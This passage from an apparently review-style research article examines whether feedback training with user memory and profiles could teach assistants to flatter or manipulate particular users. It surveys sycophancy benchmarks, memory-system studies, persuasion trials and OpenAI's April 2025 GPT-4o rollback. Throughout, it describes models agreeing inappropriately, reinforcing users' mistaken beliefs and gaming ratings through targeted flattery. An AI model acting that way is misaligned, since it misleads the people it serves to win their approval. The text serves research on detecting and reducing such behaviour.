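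The researchers also trained a simple reward model on 291 clear preferences. It scores each pair on 12 features, such as length, the relevance of the memories and whether a reply assumes too much about the person, and weights them the same way for everyone. For participants who were not in the training data, it predicted the preferred reply 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent without the memory features, a difference of only about 17 pairs. But participants who repeated the task three days later confirmed their strong preferences just 73.9 percent of the time, so there was little room to do better.

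This is modest but direct evidence that a reward model's score can reflect user context for real strangers, which is one of the conditions for targeting. The researchers have not yet used the reward model to train an assistant.

Existing reward models did poorly on the same task. One that received the memories chose the reply that used them in 81 percent of pairs, whereas participants chose it in 45 percent. Jin and colleagues used a different existing reward model to judge what a persona's owner would like. If that model had a similar bias, training would teach the assistant to personalize more than people want.

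### When better ratings are not better service

Gârbacea describes personalization as a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits some people and makes nobody worse off. Users with unusual preferences get better replies, and everyone else keeps the replies they already liked. The earlier formulas for a user-conditioned policy support this claim when benefit is measured by ratings.

In the earlier flattery example, a cue that identified gameable users perfectly would also allow a Pareto improvement in ratings. Gameable users' average rating would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and everyone else's would stay at 0.5. Calling this an improvement for the users assumes that they rate highly only what is good for them.

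The experiments on personalized training don't test that assumption. They mostly reward differences in length, tone, expertise or taste, and none of the researchers measured whether a method had learned to exploit a user's weakness. The experiments do show that a model can learn from pooled data how to adapt to a new person, which is the ability that targeting requires. Whether training would teach a model to use that ability against the user depends on which replies get good ratings.

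Zollo and colleagues and Gârbacea both name manipulation as a risk of personalization. Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalization*, in which the model adapts to individuals only within safety rules that apply to everyone. Such a rule can forbid encouraging anyone to take methamphetamine. Writing one for "Treat yourself, you've earned it" is much harder, because a rule that protected someone with a spending problem without restricting everyone else would have to depend on the user's profile.

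## Tests of how finished models respond to memory and profiles

Developers who want safety rules to account for a user's profile need to know how profiles already affect a model's replies. Researchers test this by keeping the model's weights fixed, asking the same question with and without information about the user, and comparing the answers.

### The same question with and without a profile

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 600,000 replies at Meta from 14 models made by five companies. A language model wrote 3,298 messages for 953 of the simulated people in PersonaMem-v2. Each message invited the assistant to agree with something the person might believe.

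Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so each claim had a label showing how well the evidence supports it. A grading model sorted the replies into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flagged *inappropriate agreement* when a reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Its flags matched human judgments in about 92 percent of 398 test cases.

The experiment had 13 conditions. The table compares seven of them with the baseline, in which the model received only the message.

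| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 |
| 32,000 tokens of math, science and coding | −1.45 |
| 32,000 tokens of the person's past chats | +1.7 |
| 32,000 tokens of a different person's chats | +2.2 |
| The person's profile, then math, science and coding | +2.42 |
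| The person's profile, then their past chats | +3.53 |

At baseline, the models agreed inappropriately about 22 percent of the time on average, with individual rates from under 1 percent to 48 percent. The matching profile raised every model's rate, by amounts ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Another person's profile made almost no difference, so the mere presence of a profile can't explain the rise. But every message concerned something in the matching person's life, so the matching profile also covered the subject of the question. The experiment doesn't show whether a model agrees more because it recognizes what kind of person is asking, or because facts about someone's job or hobby make their claims about it sound better informed.

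The profile had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the message. Its effect fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 after a conversation about math, science and coding, and to 1.82 after the user's past chats, which may have repeated much of the profile. The chats also raised agreement themselves, and a different person's chats raised it slightly more than the user's did. Personal conversation therefore seems to make models a little more agreeable, no matter whose it is.

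Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect these effects to be smaller in ordinary use, because simulated people express their preferences more plainly than real people do and every message in the tests was relevant to the profile. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the results in either direction.

### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 American college students to take their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects from coursework and coding to food and stress.

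Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong each time. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full history, or with a short memory profile based on that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
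|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the memory profiles had a much larger effect than the conversations they summarized. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that came with each profile may have mattered more than the information in it. Two other results support this. Conversations unrelated to the student also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. And in the two models the researchers checked, agreement did not depend significantly on how accurately the model could describe the student's personality.

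Such an instruction can't explain the difference between matching and mismatched profiles in Meta's experiment, because the models received both in the same way. The two studies may have had different results because they used different kinds of questions. Meta's messages were about each person's own interests, while any student could have asked about the ten conflicts, so the details in a student's profile were probably less relevant.

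GPT-5.1's results show that a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable. Llama 4 Scout's results are harder to interpret. It produced nonsense when given 38 percent of the students' histories, so the researchers left those out. They suspect that it was also bad at writing memory profiles.

In a separate test of political framing, students rated explanations of government policies that Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 Mini had written with and without the student's history. The history alone did not bring the explanations significantly closer to the student's views. But when the model could infer those views very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing. Each model therefore framed policies differently depending on what students had revealed, with no change to its weights, although the experiment can't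 show whether training on ratings caused this.

### Agreement for people who want it

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also have some evidence on whether models agree more with people who want agreement, which would be targeting, unlike a general rise in agreement. Two language models scored 949 of the simulated people on how much their descriptions suggested a wish for validation. The scale ran from people who welcome counterarguments to people who find disagreement uncomfortable.

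Without profiles, messages written for validation-seekers drew slightly less inappropriate agreement, with odds about 7 percent lower for each standard deviation of the score. Adding the matching profile removed that difference, so the profile raised agreement slightly more for people who wanted it, as targeting would predict. This evidence is weak because the effect is small, the researchers analyzed it after the main experiment, and the messages came from the same descriptions as the scores, so they may have differed in ways the analysis couldn't correct for.

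The tone of the message itself was much more strongly associated with agreement. The models' baseline rate was 34.2 percent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent when the user invited criticism. The grader also considered the user's openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate, so part of this gap may come from the grading.

### What memory systems keep

A commercial assistant usually relies on what its memory system keeps from earlier conversations rather than on a profile written by researchers, and what the system keeps can matter more than the conversations themselves. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIST, a benchmark that compares three commercial memory systems with the raw chat history. One language model played a user with a mistaken belief and talked to another playing the assistant, for up to four turns each.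 A third model then answered a question on the same subject, with access to either the full conversation or the notes a memory system had extracted from it.

MIST measures how often a model adopts the user's wrong answer to a question it answers correctly without context. On 200 moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 adopted the wrong answer 5.7 percent of the time when given the chat history, but 18.1 percent with notes from the memory system Zep, 34.3 percent with MemOS and 41.2 percent with Mem0. Its accuracy with Mem0 fell to 55.7 percent, where guessing would give 50. On 398 science and medical questions the increase was much smaller, from 1.1 percent with the chat history to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent with the memory systems. The other four models were also more sycophantic with memory.

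Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to extraction, because the notes keep the user's claim but often omit the assistant's correction. When simulated assistants pushed back on a user's moral misconception instead of supporting it, later sycophancy fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent with Zep, but only from 43.7 to 42.1 percent with Mem0. If the user then accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9 percent.

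Sycophancy on the moral dilemmas also varied with the prompt format. It was 21.4 percent when the researchers put the full conversation into the format they used for memories, and 12.6 percent when they put it into a minimal format. Labeling a user's earlier remark as a "memory" may therefore give it more weight than it would have as part of a conversation.

Correct beliefs also influenced the models. When a model had originally answered a moral dilemma wrong and the user's stored belief was right, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led the model to the right answer about 87 percent of the time. The models seem to have treated the notes as guidance about the answer, which could happen without any learned tendency to seek approval.

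*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of independence. It tested six models on 1,700 questions about 20 users, both without memory and with four memory methods. Some questions contain false statements or moral disputes in which the user wants support. The benchmark scores each reply from 0, for complete deference, to 100, for complete resistance. GPT-4o-mini's score on false statements was 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. On moral disputes, the score fell from 83.4 to between 43.4 and 51.0.

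GPT-4o-mini was about as sycophantic when given passages retrieved from old conversations as when given notes that a memory system had extracted and organized. This makes it less certain that extraction is the main problem outside MIST. The models also brought personal details into answers to questions unrelated to the user, such as one about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS.

### Agents that write down what they agreed to

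Some assistants manage their own notes, so agreeing with a user in one conversation can affect the next. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 models on two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Over five turns, a simulated user made a questionable claim, for instance that discarding belongings is never the right way to deal with clutter. The researchers then asked three neutral questions in a new session, such as a request for a decluttering guide for a client. The agent could see any notes it had written, but not the first conversation.

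The later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1 percent of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent when it hadn't. These figures average four measures, including whether an answer sides with the user and whether it treats the claim as fact. The agents decided what to save, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap only slightly, from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points.

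The agents often changed the claim when they saved it. In 38.8 percent of the runs, the saved version gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by turning an opinion into a settled preference. The user's wording also affected what the agents saved. Under Hermes-Agent, they saved 74 percent of claims that users presented as signed notes and 23 percent of those presented as opinions.

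Newer models did much better overall. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 15.2 percent for GPT-6 Sol. But in the latest generation of the four model families compared over time, saving a claim still raised the failure rate from 16.8 to 40.8 percent.

The agent therefore writes part of the user context it will later read. If it records a passing remark as a lasting trait, its later replies will fit its record of the user, which may be wrong.

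### Gating, rewriting and doubting memories

*Memory gating* means withholding a profile or memory unless it is needed to answer the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest doing this when a user needs factual correction, but they didn't test it. At best, it would make a model behave as it does without memory, and in their experiment a model without memory still agreed inappropriately 22 percent of the time.

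A gate also has to separate relevant memories from irrelevant ones. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems return stored notes even for unrelated questions. A minimum similarity score could filter out many of these notes, but not those returned for questions that only seem to concern the user. One system's notes for such questions had an average similarity of about 80 percent.

The researchers then tried five methods that filter or compress memories after retrieval. The most effective improved scores on their benchmark by up to 20 percent, but some of these methods lowered scores by as much as 8.5 percent on a separate test of recalling and using personal information. Methods that kept recall stable improved benchmark scores by no more than 6.7 percent.

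Bensal and colleagues had more success by changing how Mem0 writes or presents its notes.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Accuracy on a memory test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extracting the assistant's remarks as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replacing extracted notes with a prose summary | 12.8% | 75.7% |

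The last two changes reduced sycophancy without harming recall, which suggests that much of the problem comes from current designs. But neither is ready for use. The researchers got Mem0 to extract the assistant's remarks by labeling them as the user's, so the notes often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. The summaries have no way to reconcile new information with old, and Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as histories grow.

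Mao and colleagues tested remedies for agents on one model, MiniMax-M3. Under Hermes-Agent, when the follow-up questions stayed on the same subject, the failure rate was 36.3 percent with no correction and 33.6 percent when the user took the claim back in conversation. Asking the agent to correct or delete its note lowered the rate to 30.3 percent, and telling it to treat every note as unverified lowered it to 27.8 percent. They didn't measure how much useful personalization the agents lost. The loss could be considerable with the last instruction, since the agent may also doubt useful notes, such as one about a food allergy.

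A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced the failure rate across all tasks from 35.3 to 29.3 percent, about the rate in runs where the agent had saved nothing. The instruction therefore worked as well as later correction, although the agent still saved the claim in 14.2 percent of runs, down from 22.8 percent.

These remedies mostly address a user's stated beliefs. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, training linked an ordinary fact, the user's favorite color, to a harmful tactic. A warning about misconceptions probably wouldn't help in such cases because the fact is correct. Gating might work better, since the system would have no reason to retrieve a favorite color for a question about gambling.

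### Where the extra agreement could come from

A finished model might defer to a profile for at least three reasons. It may have picked up the habit from its initial training text, because people tend to write to suit their readers. It may also treat the profile as an instruction, especially when the developer tells it to personalize. Or training on people's reactions may have taught it that certain users give better ratings when it agrees with them. Each of these can produce the rise in agreement that these studies report, and none of the tests alone can distinguish between them.

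Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the role of feedback using three public datasets in which people chose between replies. They calculated how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap in favor of agreement (points) | Pairs with equal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 10.6 | 39.6% |
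| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 8.6 | 51.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 | 69.8% |

These gaps are modest, and they were often largest where agreement was warranted. For accurate factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets. The results therefore give only limited support to the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery.

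The averages hide large differences. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap favored agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but went against it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Across the datasets, people also preferred agreement more strongly in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A reward model that receives the conversation could learn this pattern. The researchers analyzed the choices without training a model on them, so their results don't show whether any commercial model learned it from such data.

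They did train Llama 3.2 3B on a different kind of feedback, scores from a language model that followed a written rubric. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, for which an automated judge already tended to favor sycophantic replies. For each value, they trained one copy with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. The social harmony rubric, for example, rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

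After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for their counterparts. The difference was only 0.3 points after ten steps. The models trained to emphasize the values had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, but the researchers had picked values likely to show this effect. When they chose 20 values at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

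This experiment shows that a scoring rule can make a model more agreeable even if agreement is never a stated goal. But this experiment compares rubrics, and the profile experiment uses finished models, so neither can show whether feedback training makes a model respond differently to different users.

### Swapping profiles before and after training

A more direct test would take one model before and after training on user feedback and swap the profiles attached to identical messages. Let a(M, c) be the rate of inappropriate agreement by model M with profile c. M₀ is the model before training on feedback and M₁ the model afterward. The profile c₁ belongs to a user who rates flattery highly, and c₀ to one who doesn't. The quantity of interest is

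D = [ a(M₁, c₁) − a(M₁, c₀) ] − [ a(M₀, c₁) − a(M₀, c₀) ]

The second bracket measures how differently the model treated the two users before feedback training, whether that difference came from ordinary text or earlier instruction training. D is the difference that feedback training added. The invented rates below show how D separates general sycophancy from targeting.

| Model | Profile of a user who rewards flattery | Profile of a user who doesn't | D |
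|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 30% | 25% | – |
| After, more sycophantic with everyone | 45% | 40% | 0 |
| After, targeting | 40% | 15% | 20 points |

In the last row, the average over the two profiles is still 27.5 percent, as it was before training.

Williams and colleagues came close to this test with their simulated users. They knew that the therapy chatbot behaved well before training, and they swapped Mateo's profile afterward. Doing the same with a commercial assistant would require the versions from before and after the feedback stage, which outsiders usually don't have. They could run the test on an open model if they had ratings from people who agreed to share their profiles.

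A positive D might only mean that feedback training made the model better at following any profile. To check this, a developer could train another copy to follow harmless preferences, such as diet or reply length, without using approval ratings. If that copy showed the same D, better instruction following would be enough to explain it. The developer could also train a copy on approval ratings with the profiles shuffled among users, so that a profile no longer predicted its owner's reactions. Targeting based on stored profiles should then disappear, although the model might also learn to ignore profiles altogether.

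The test should classify users by how they actually rate replies, since a model may have learned a cue that looks unrelated to wanting approval. Changing one profile detail at a time could then reveal the cue. If agreement rates are around 25 percent, a conventional statistical test would need about 2,400 independent replies per combination of model and profile type to have a good chance of detecting a D of 5 points, and nearly 59,000 to detect a D of 1 point.

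Choosing profiles at random would make a rare group very hard to detect. If training raised inappropriate agreement by 20 points for 2 percent of users and left everyone else's replies unchanged, the average over all profiles would rise by only 0.4 points.

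## Experiments on people: how much tailoring to the person gains

Swapping user profiles before and after training would show whether feedback had taught a model to treat users differently. Feedback pushes a model to do so more strongly when people like a reply chosen for them much more than the reply that does best with everyone. If real people hardly differ in which replies they prefer, a model with user context could learn to target them, but training would barely reward it for doing so.

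### Defining the gain

For a given message, let r(c, y) be the average rating that people with context c give to reply y. The *gain from tailoring* is

G = E꜀[ max_y r(c, y) ] − max_y E꜀[ r(c, y) ]

The first term uses the best reply for each context, and the second uses the best single reply for everyone. G can't be negative, because a model given the context can still use that single reply every time. G is zero whenever the same reply is best in every context, even if some people like that reply far more than others do.

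In the earlier flattery example, a perfect cue would give a G of 0.008, because only 2 percent of users rate their replies 0.4 higher.

No trial can measure G directly, because nobody can try every reply on every person, so researchers compare an AI that has information about the person with one that doesn't. The result depends on both how much people differ and how well the AI uses the information, and it can be negative if the AI uses the information badly. Most of these trials measure persuasion, meaning how far people's opinions move, which isn't what a thumbs-up rewards.

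### Trials of tailored persuasion

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers gave half of the opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to persuade.

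When GPT-4 had facts about the person it was debating, that person's odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent who had no such facts. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 26.0 to 160.7 percent. But this comparison changes both the debater and the information. With GPT-4 lacking the facts, the estimated odds were still 21.9 percent higher than with the human opponents (interval −16.2 to 77.3).

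Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. The original article reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and gave the difference as 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 (P = 0.07). About 150 debates in each condition are too few to tell whether the facts helped a great deal or not at all.

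Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had a far larger sample of 76,977 British adults, who talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The models had instructions to persuade, and participants gave their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways:

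- They put the participant's initial score, and a written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a reward model on the same information to predict which of several candidate replies would persuade that participant best.

Across all methods and studies, tailoring moved opinions another 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method gained more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so the gain from tailoring was equal to about a twentieth of that. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

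The third method came closest of any in these trials to feedback training with user context, because the score depended on who the person was. But each conversation used one randomly chosen strategy, such as storytelling or giving evidence, and the reward model could choose only among replies written under that strategy. It couldn't learn to tell stories to one kind of person and cite statistics to another, so 0.43 points may understate what a system that could also choose the strategy would gain.

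Experiments with written political messages have mostly found no gain from tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that AI-written arguments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that tailored ones did better than a single generic message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for GPT-4's tailored messages, however many personal attributes went into them. In a later exchange of letters, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, warned against reading their null result as proof that tailoring doesn't work, since they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it.

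By contrast, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across seven experiments, with 1,788 people in total, that messages matched to a person's psychological profile had significantly more influence than unmatched ones.

### Why the trials disagree

The results disagree partly because they use different baselines. The main figure from the debates compares AI with human opponents, while the political trials compare AI with AI. The second comparison is the relevant one here, because an assistant's developer is choosing between two policies for the same model.

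The benefit of tailoring probably depends on the topic too. The best argument for a tax policy may be much the same for everyone, which is one of the explanations the microtargeting paper gives for its null result. Matz and colleagues included consumer marketing, where people's tastes differ. They also measured, among other things, how persuasive people found a message, which is closer to a rating than to a change of mind.

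More personal data doesn't seem to be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues' models were given each participant's position and the reason for it, arguably the most useful thing a debater could know, and still gained little. But none of these persuasion trials gave the AI months of someone's conversations, and most relied on what the model had already learned about which arguments persuade which people. What GPT-4 had learned about small demographic groups may have been inaccurate, which is another explanation from the microtargeting experiment. Feedback training could correct such errors if there are real differences in what persuades people.

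Persuasion also fades, which limits what a long credit horizon could reward. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 at follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues found a more lasting effect, with 36 to 42 percent remaining after a month. Neither figure isolates the part due to tailoring.

A change in opinion also does not guarantee a change in behavior. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which 407 people dealt with a fictional situation they had no prior opinions about. The cues that changed how much people were persuaded did not detectably change how much they relied on the assistant.

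### The gain in approval

The best estimate of the gain in ratings comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for which 530 people from 52 countries returned two years after rating chatbots for the PRISM dataset. Each person talked with four versions of a Llama model side by side without knowing which was which. One was the generic model. Another had the person's demographics in its prompt, sometimes with a summary of their preferences. The researchers had trained the other two on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's pooled choices and the other with Li and colleagues' method, which learns a vector for each person.

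| Version | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| User context in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Trained with a vector per person | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |

The vectors therefore added 1.46 points beyond pooled training alone. That difference was statistically significant, but in their final rankings people ranked the two trained versions first about equally often.

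This result supports the dilution argument fairly well, because three quarters of the improvement over the generic model came from learning what people like in general. The estimate of how much tailoring adds may be low, though, because PRISM had only about 45 ratings per person, and they were two years old. Kirk and colleagues also point out that the pooled version may already do some tailoring, since people with different preferences tend to write different prompts.

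The version with user context in its prompt did worse than the generic model, largely because it wrote shorter replies. Once the researchers adjusted for length, its disadvantage in people's choices and rankings was no longer significant. So the negative figure reflects poor use of the information and is weak evidence of how much people differ.

Profiles also predicted people's preferences poorly. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it play that person. When shown the real conversations, it picked the person's favorite version 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their first choice 68.8 percent of the time. The simulated raters used by Williams and colleagues did not have this uncertainty.

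### A week of advice with and without memory

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested memory over several sessions in *Tailored to you*. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with summaries of their earlier conversations, one with a profile from a long intake survey, or one with no personal information.

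Participants rated the first two chatbots as much more personalized but did not like them better. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the week in all three groups, and no faster with personal information. People found all three chatbots' replies about equally appropriate. The researchers planned their sample to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a small gain.

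After the first session, people in both personalized groups reported being less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey profile. The memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the instructions to personalize, which both chatbots received, caused the effect.

Two exploratory results are more worrying. In a task after the last session, people who had used the memory chatbot accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the control group did (0.17 standard deviations), but not more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal details also grew faster over the week than in the control group, which would give an assistant more context. Neither result is corrected for the number of outcomes tested, so either could be chance. If the first is real, memory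 gave the chatbot slightly more influence without improving its ratings, so there is no reason to expect training on ratings to reinforce that influence.

### Flattery that most people like

People reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot.

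Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher. In the live conversations the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.27 to 0.66), and intention to use the chatbot again rose by 0.61 points (0.33 to 0.88). The same people were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

This fits the modest preference for agreement in public preference datasets, and the PRISM-X results. In PRISM-X, both trained versions were half a point more sycophantic than the untrained ones on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher when reply length and other traits were the same.

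If people generally like flattery, G is smaller, because the best single reply for everyone is already a flattering one. A small gain from tailoring is therefore evidence against targeting, but not evidence that pooled feedback is safe.

People can also approve of a reply more without being more influenced by it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written a reply and told others that an AI had written the same reply. Participants rated it more favorably when told a person had written it, by 0.64 points for quality, but sycophancy swayed both groups' judgment about equally.

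### Do people differ in how they rate flattery?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether demographics, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits changed the effect of sycophancy. Some traits changed how much it swayed people's judgment. In one experiment, people with a positive attitude to AI became more convinced than others that they were in the right. But no trait significantly changed the effect on ratings or on the intention to return. On this evidence, an assistant trained on ratings would gain little by singling out the people whom flattery misleads most.

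The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because differences between groups are much harder to detect than an average effect. The interval for the live conversations implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If a trait divided the 800 participants in half, the effect of flattery would have to differ by about 0.56 points between the halves for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is larger than the average effect.

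The two groups' ratings also overlapped heavily. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the sycophantic group would rate their chatbot higher than a random person from the other group would rate theirs about 59 percent of the time. Many people may prefer criticism, but the experiment can't identify them because each participant used only one kind of chatbot. It also had no neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show how people would rate a reply that merely withheld praise.

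### A large gain in a small minority

An average gain near zero can hide a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points could mean that tailoring moved everybody by 0.43 points. It could also mean that tailoring did nothing for 98 percent of people and moved the other 2 percent by 21.5 points, since

0.02 × 21.5 = 0.43

If ratings behaved in the second way, training would strongly favor treating the 2 percent differently if the model could recognize them.

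The number of people a trial would need depends on what the researchers know in advance. The figures below are for a trial in which scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, half the participants get tailored replies, and the chance of detecting the effect is 80 percent.

| What the researchers can test | Participants needed | Of whom in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| The average over everyone | about 68,000 | about 1,360 |
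| A known trait that marks the minority | about 1,500 | about 30 |
| 1,000 traits, one of which marks the minority | about 4,500 | about 90 |

The largest trial in the table is the least informative, because it would show only that the average gain is above zero and couldn't tell the two populations apart. Academic researchers could feasibly run the search through 1,000 traits, even with its strict correction for testing so many, but it works only if one of the traits marks the minority. A combination of several weak cues would be much harder to find.

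The PRISM-X gain can't all come from 2 percent of users, because they would have to rate their tailored replies 73 points higher on a 100-point scale. Ten percent of users could account for it with a gain of about 15 points each. The live experiment on flattery is far less able to rule out an effect concentrated in a small group. Two percent of its 800 participants is about 16 people, or eight per chatbot, and the estimated effect for them would be uncertain by about 1.4 points in either direction, three times the average effect.

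## What the record of deployed assistants shows

OpenAI says ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 2 percent of them would be several million people. OpenAI could therefore detect differences between users that no academic trial is large enough to find. AI companies' published documents mostly report averages, but one describes what happened when a company gave users' ratings more influence over its model.

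### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and found that the new version was far too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday night it was changing the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

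OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies.

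A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the training score gives weight w to users' ratings and 1 − w to the primary signal. The primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.3, while users on average rate them 0.5 and 0.7. Flattery then scores higher if

0.3(1 − w) + 0.7w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true for any w above 0.6. Now suppose that one type of user rates flattery at 0.9, and that the score takes user context into account. For those users, flattery scores higher once w is above about 0.43. With a weight of 0.5, training would favor honesty for most people and flattery for that one type.

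These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no weights. But they suggest that if a developer reduced the weight on users' ratings until the general flattery stopped, targeted flattery could remain, and far fewer people would notice it.

OpenAI's checks before release missed even the general kind of sycophancy. Its offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had added to training, so a model that had learned to get good ratings would be likely to pass.

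ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own messages, which may contribute to sycophancy. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025) discusses a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that it matters whether the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies. In Lambert's account, sycophancy probably results when the same person does both, especially when that person is the user. Someone who asks whether their business plan is any good has a stake in the answer that a paid rater doesn't have. When users rate replies to their own prompts, any information the model has about the user is also information about the rater.

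### Why the update doesn't show per-user learning

OpenAI also reports that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Lambert takes this to mean that memory and similar features make sycophancy worse for some users and change nothing for most. That goes further than OpenAI's statement, because a lack of evidence for a broad effect doesn't show that most users were unaffected.

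The statement fits the laboratory tests in which adding a profile made most models more agreeable without changing their weights. The same effect could explain OpenAI's observation. ChatGPT had also just gained more user context, because in April 2025 OpenAI first let it draw on past chats beyond the list of saved memories.

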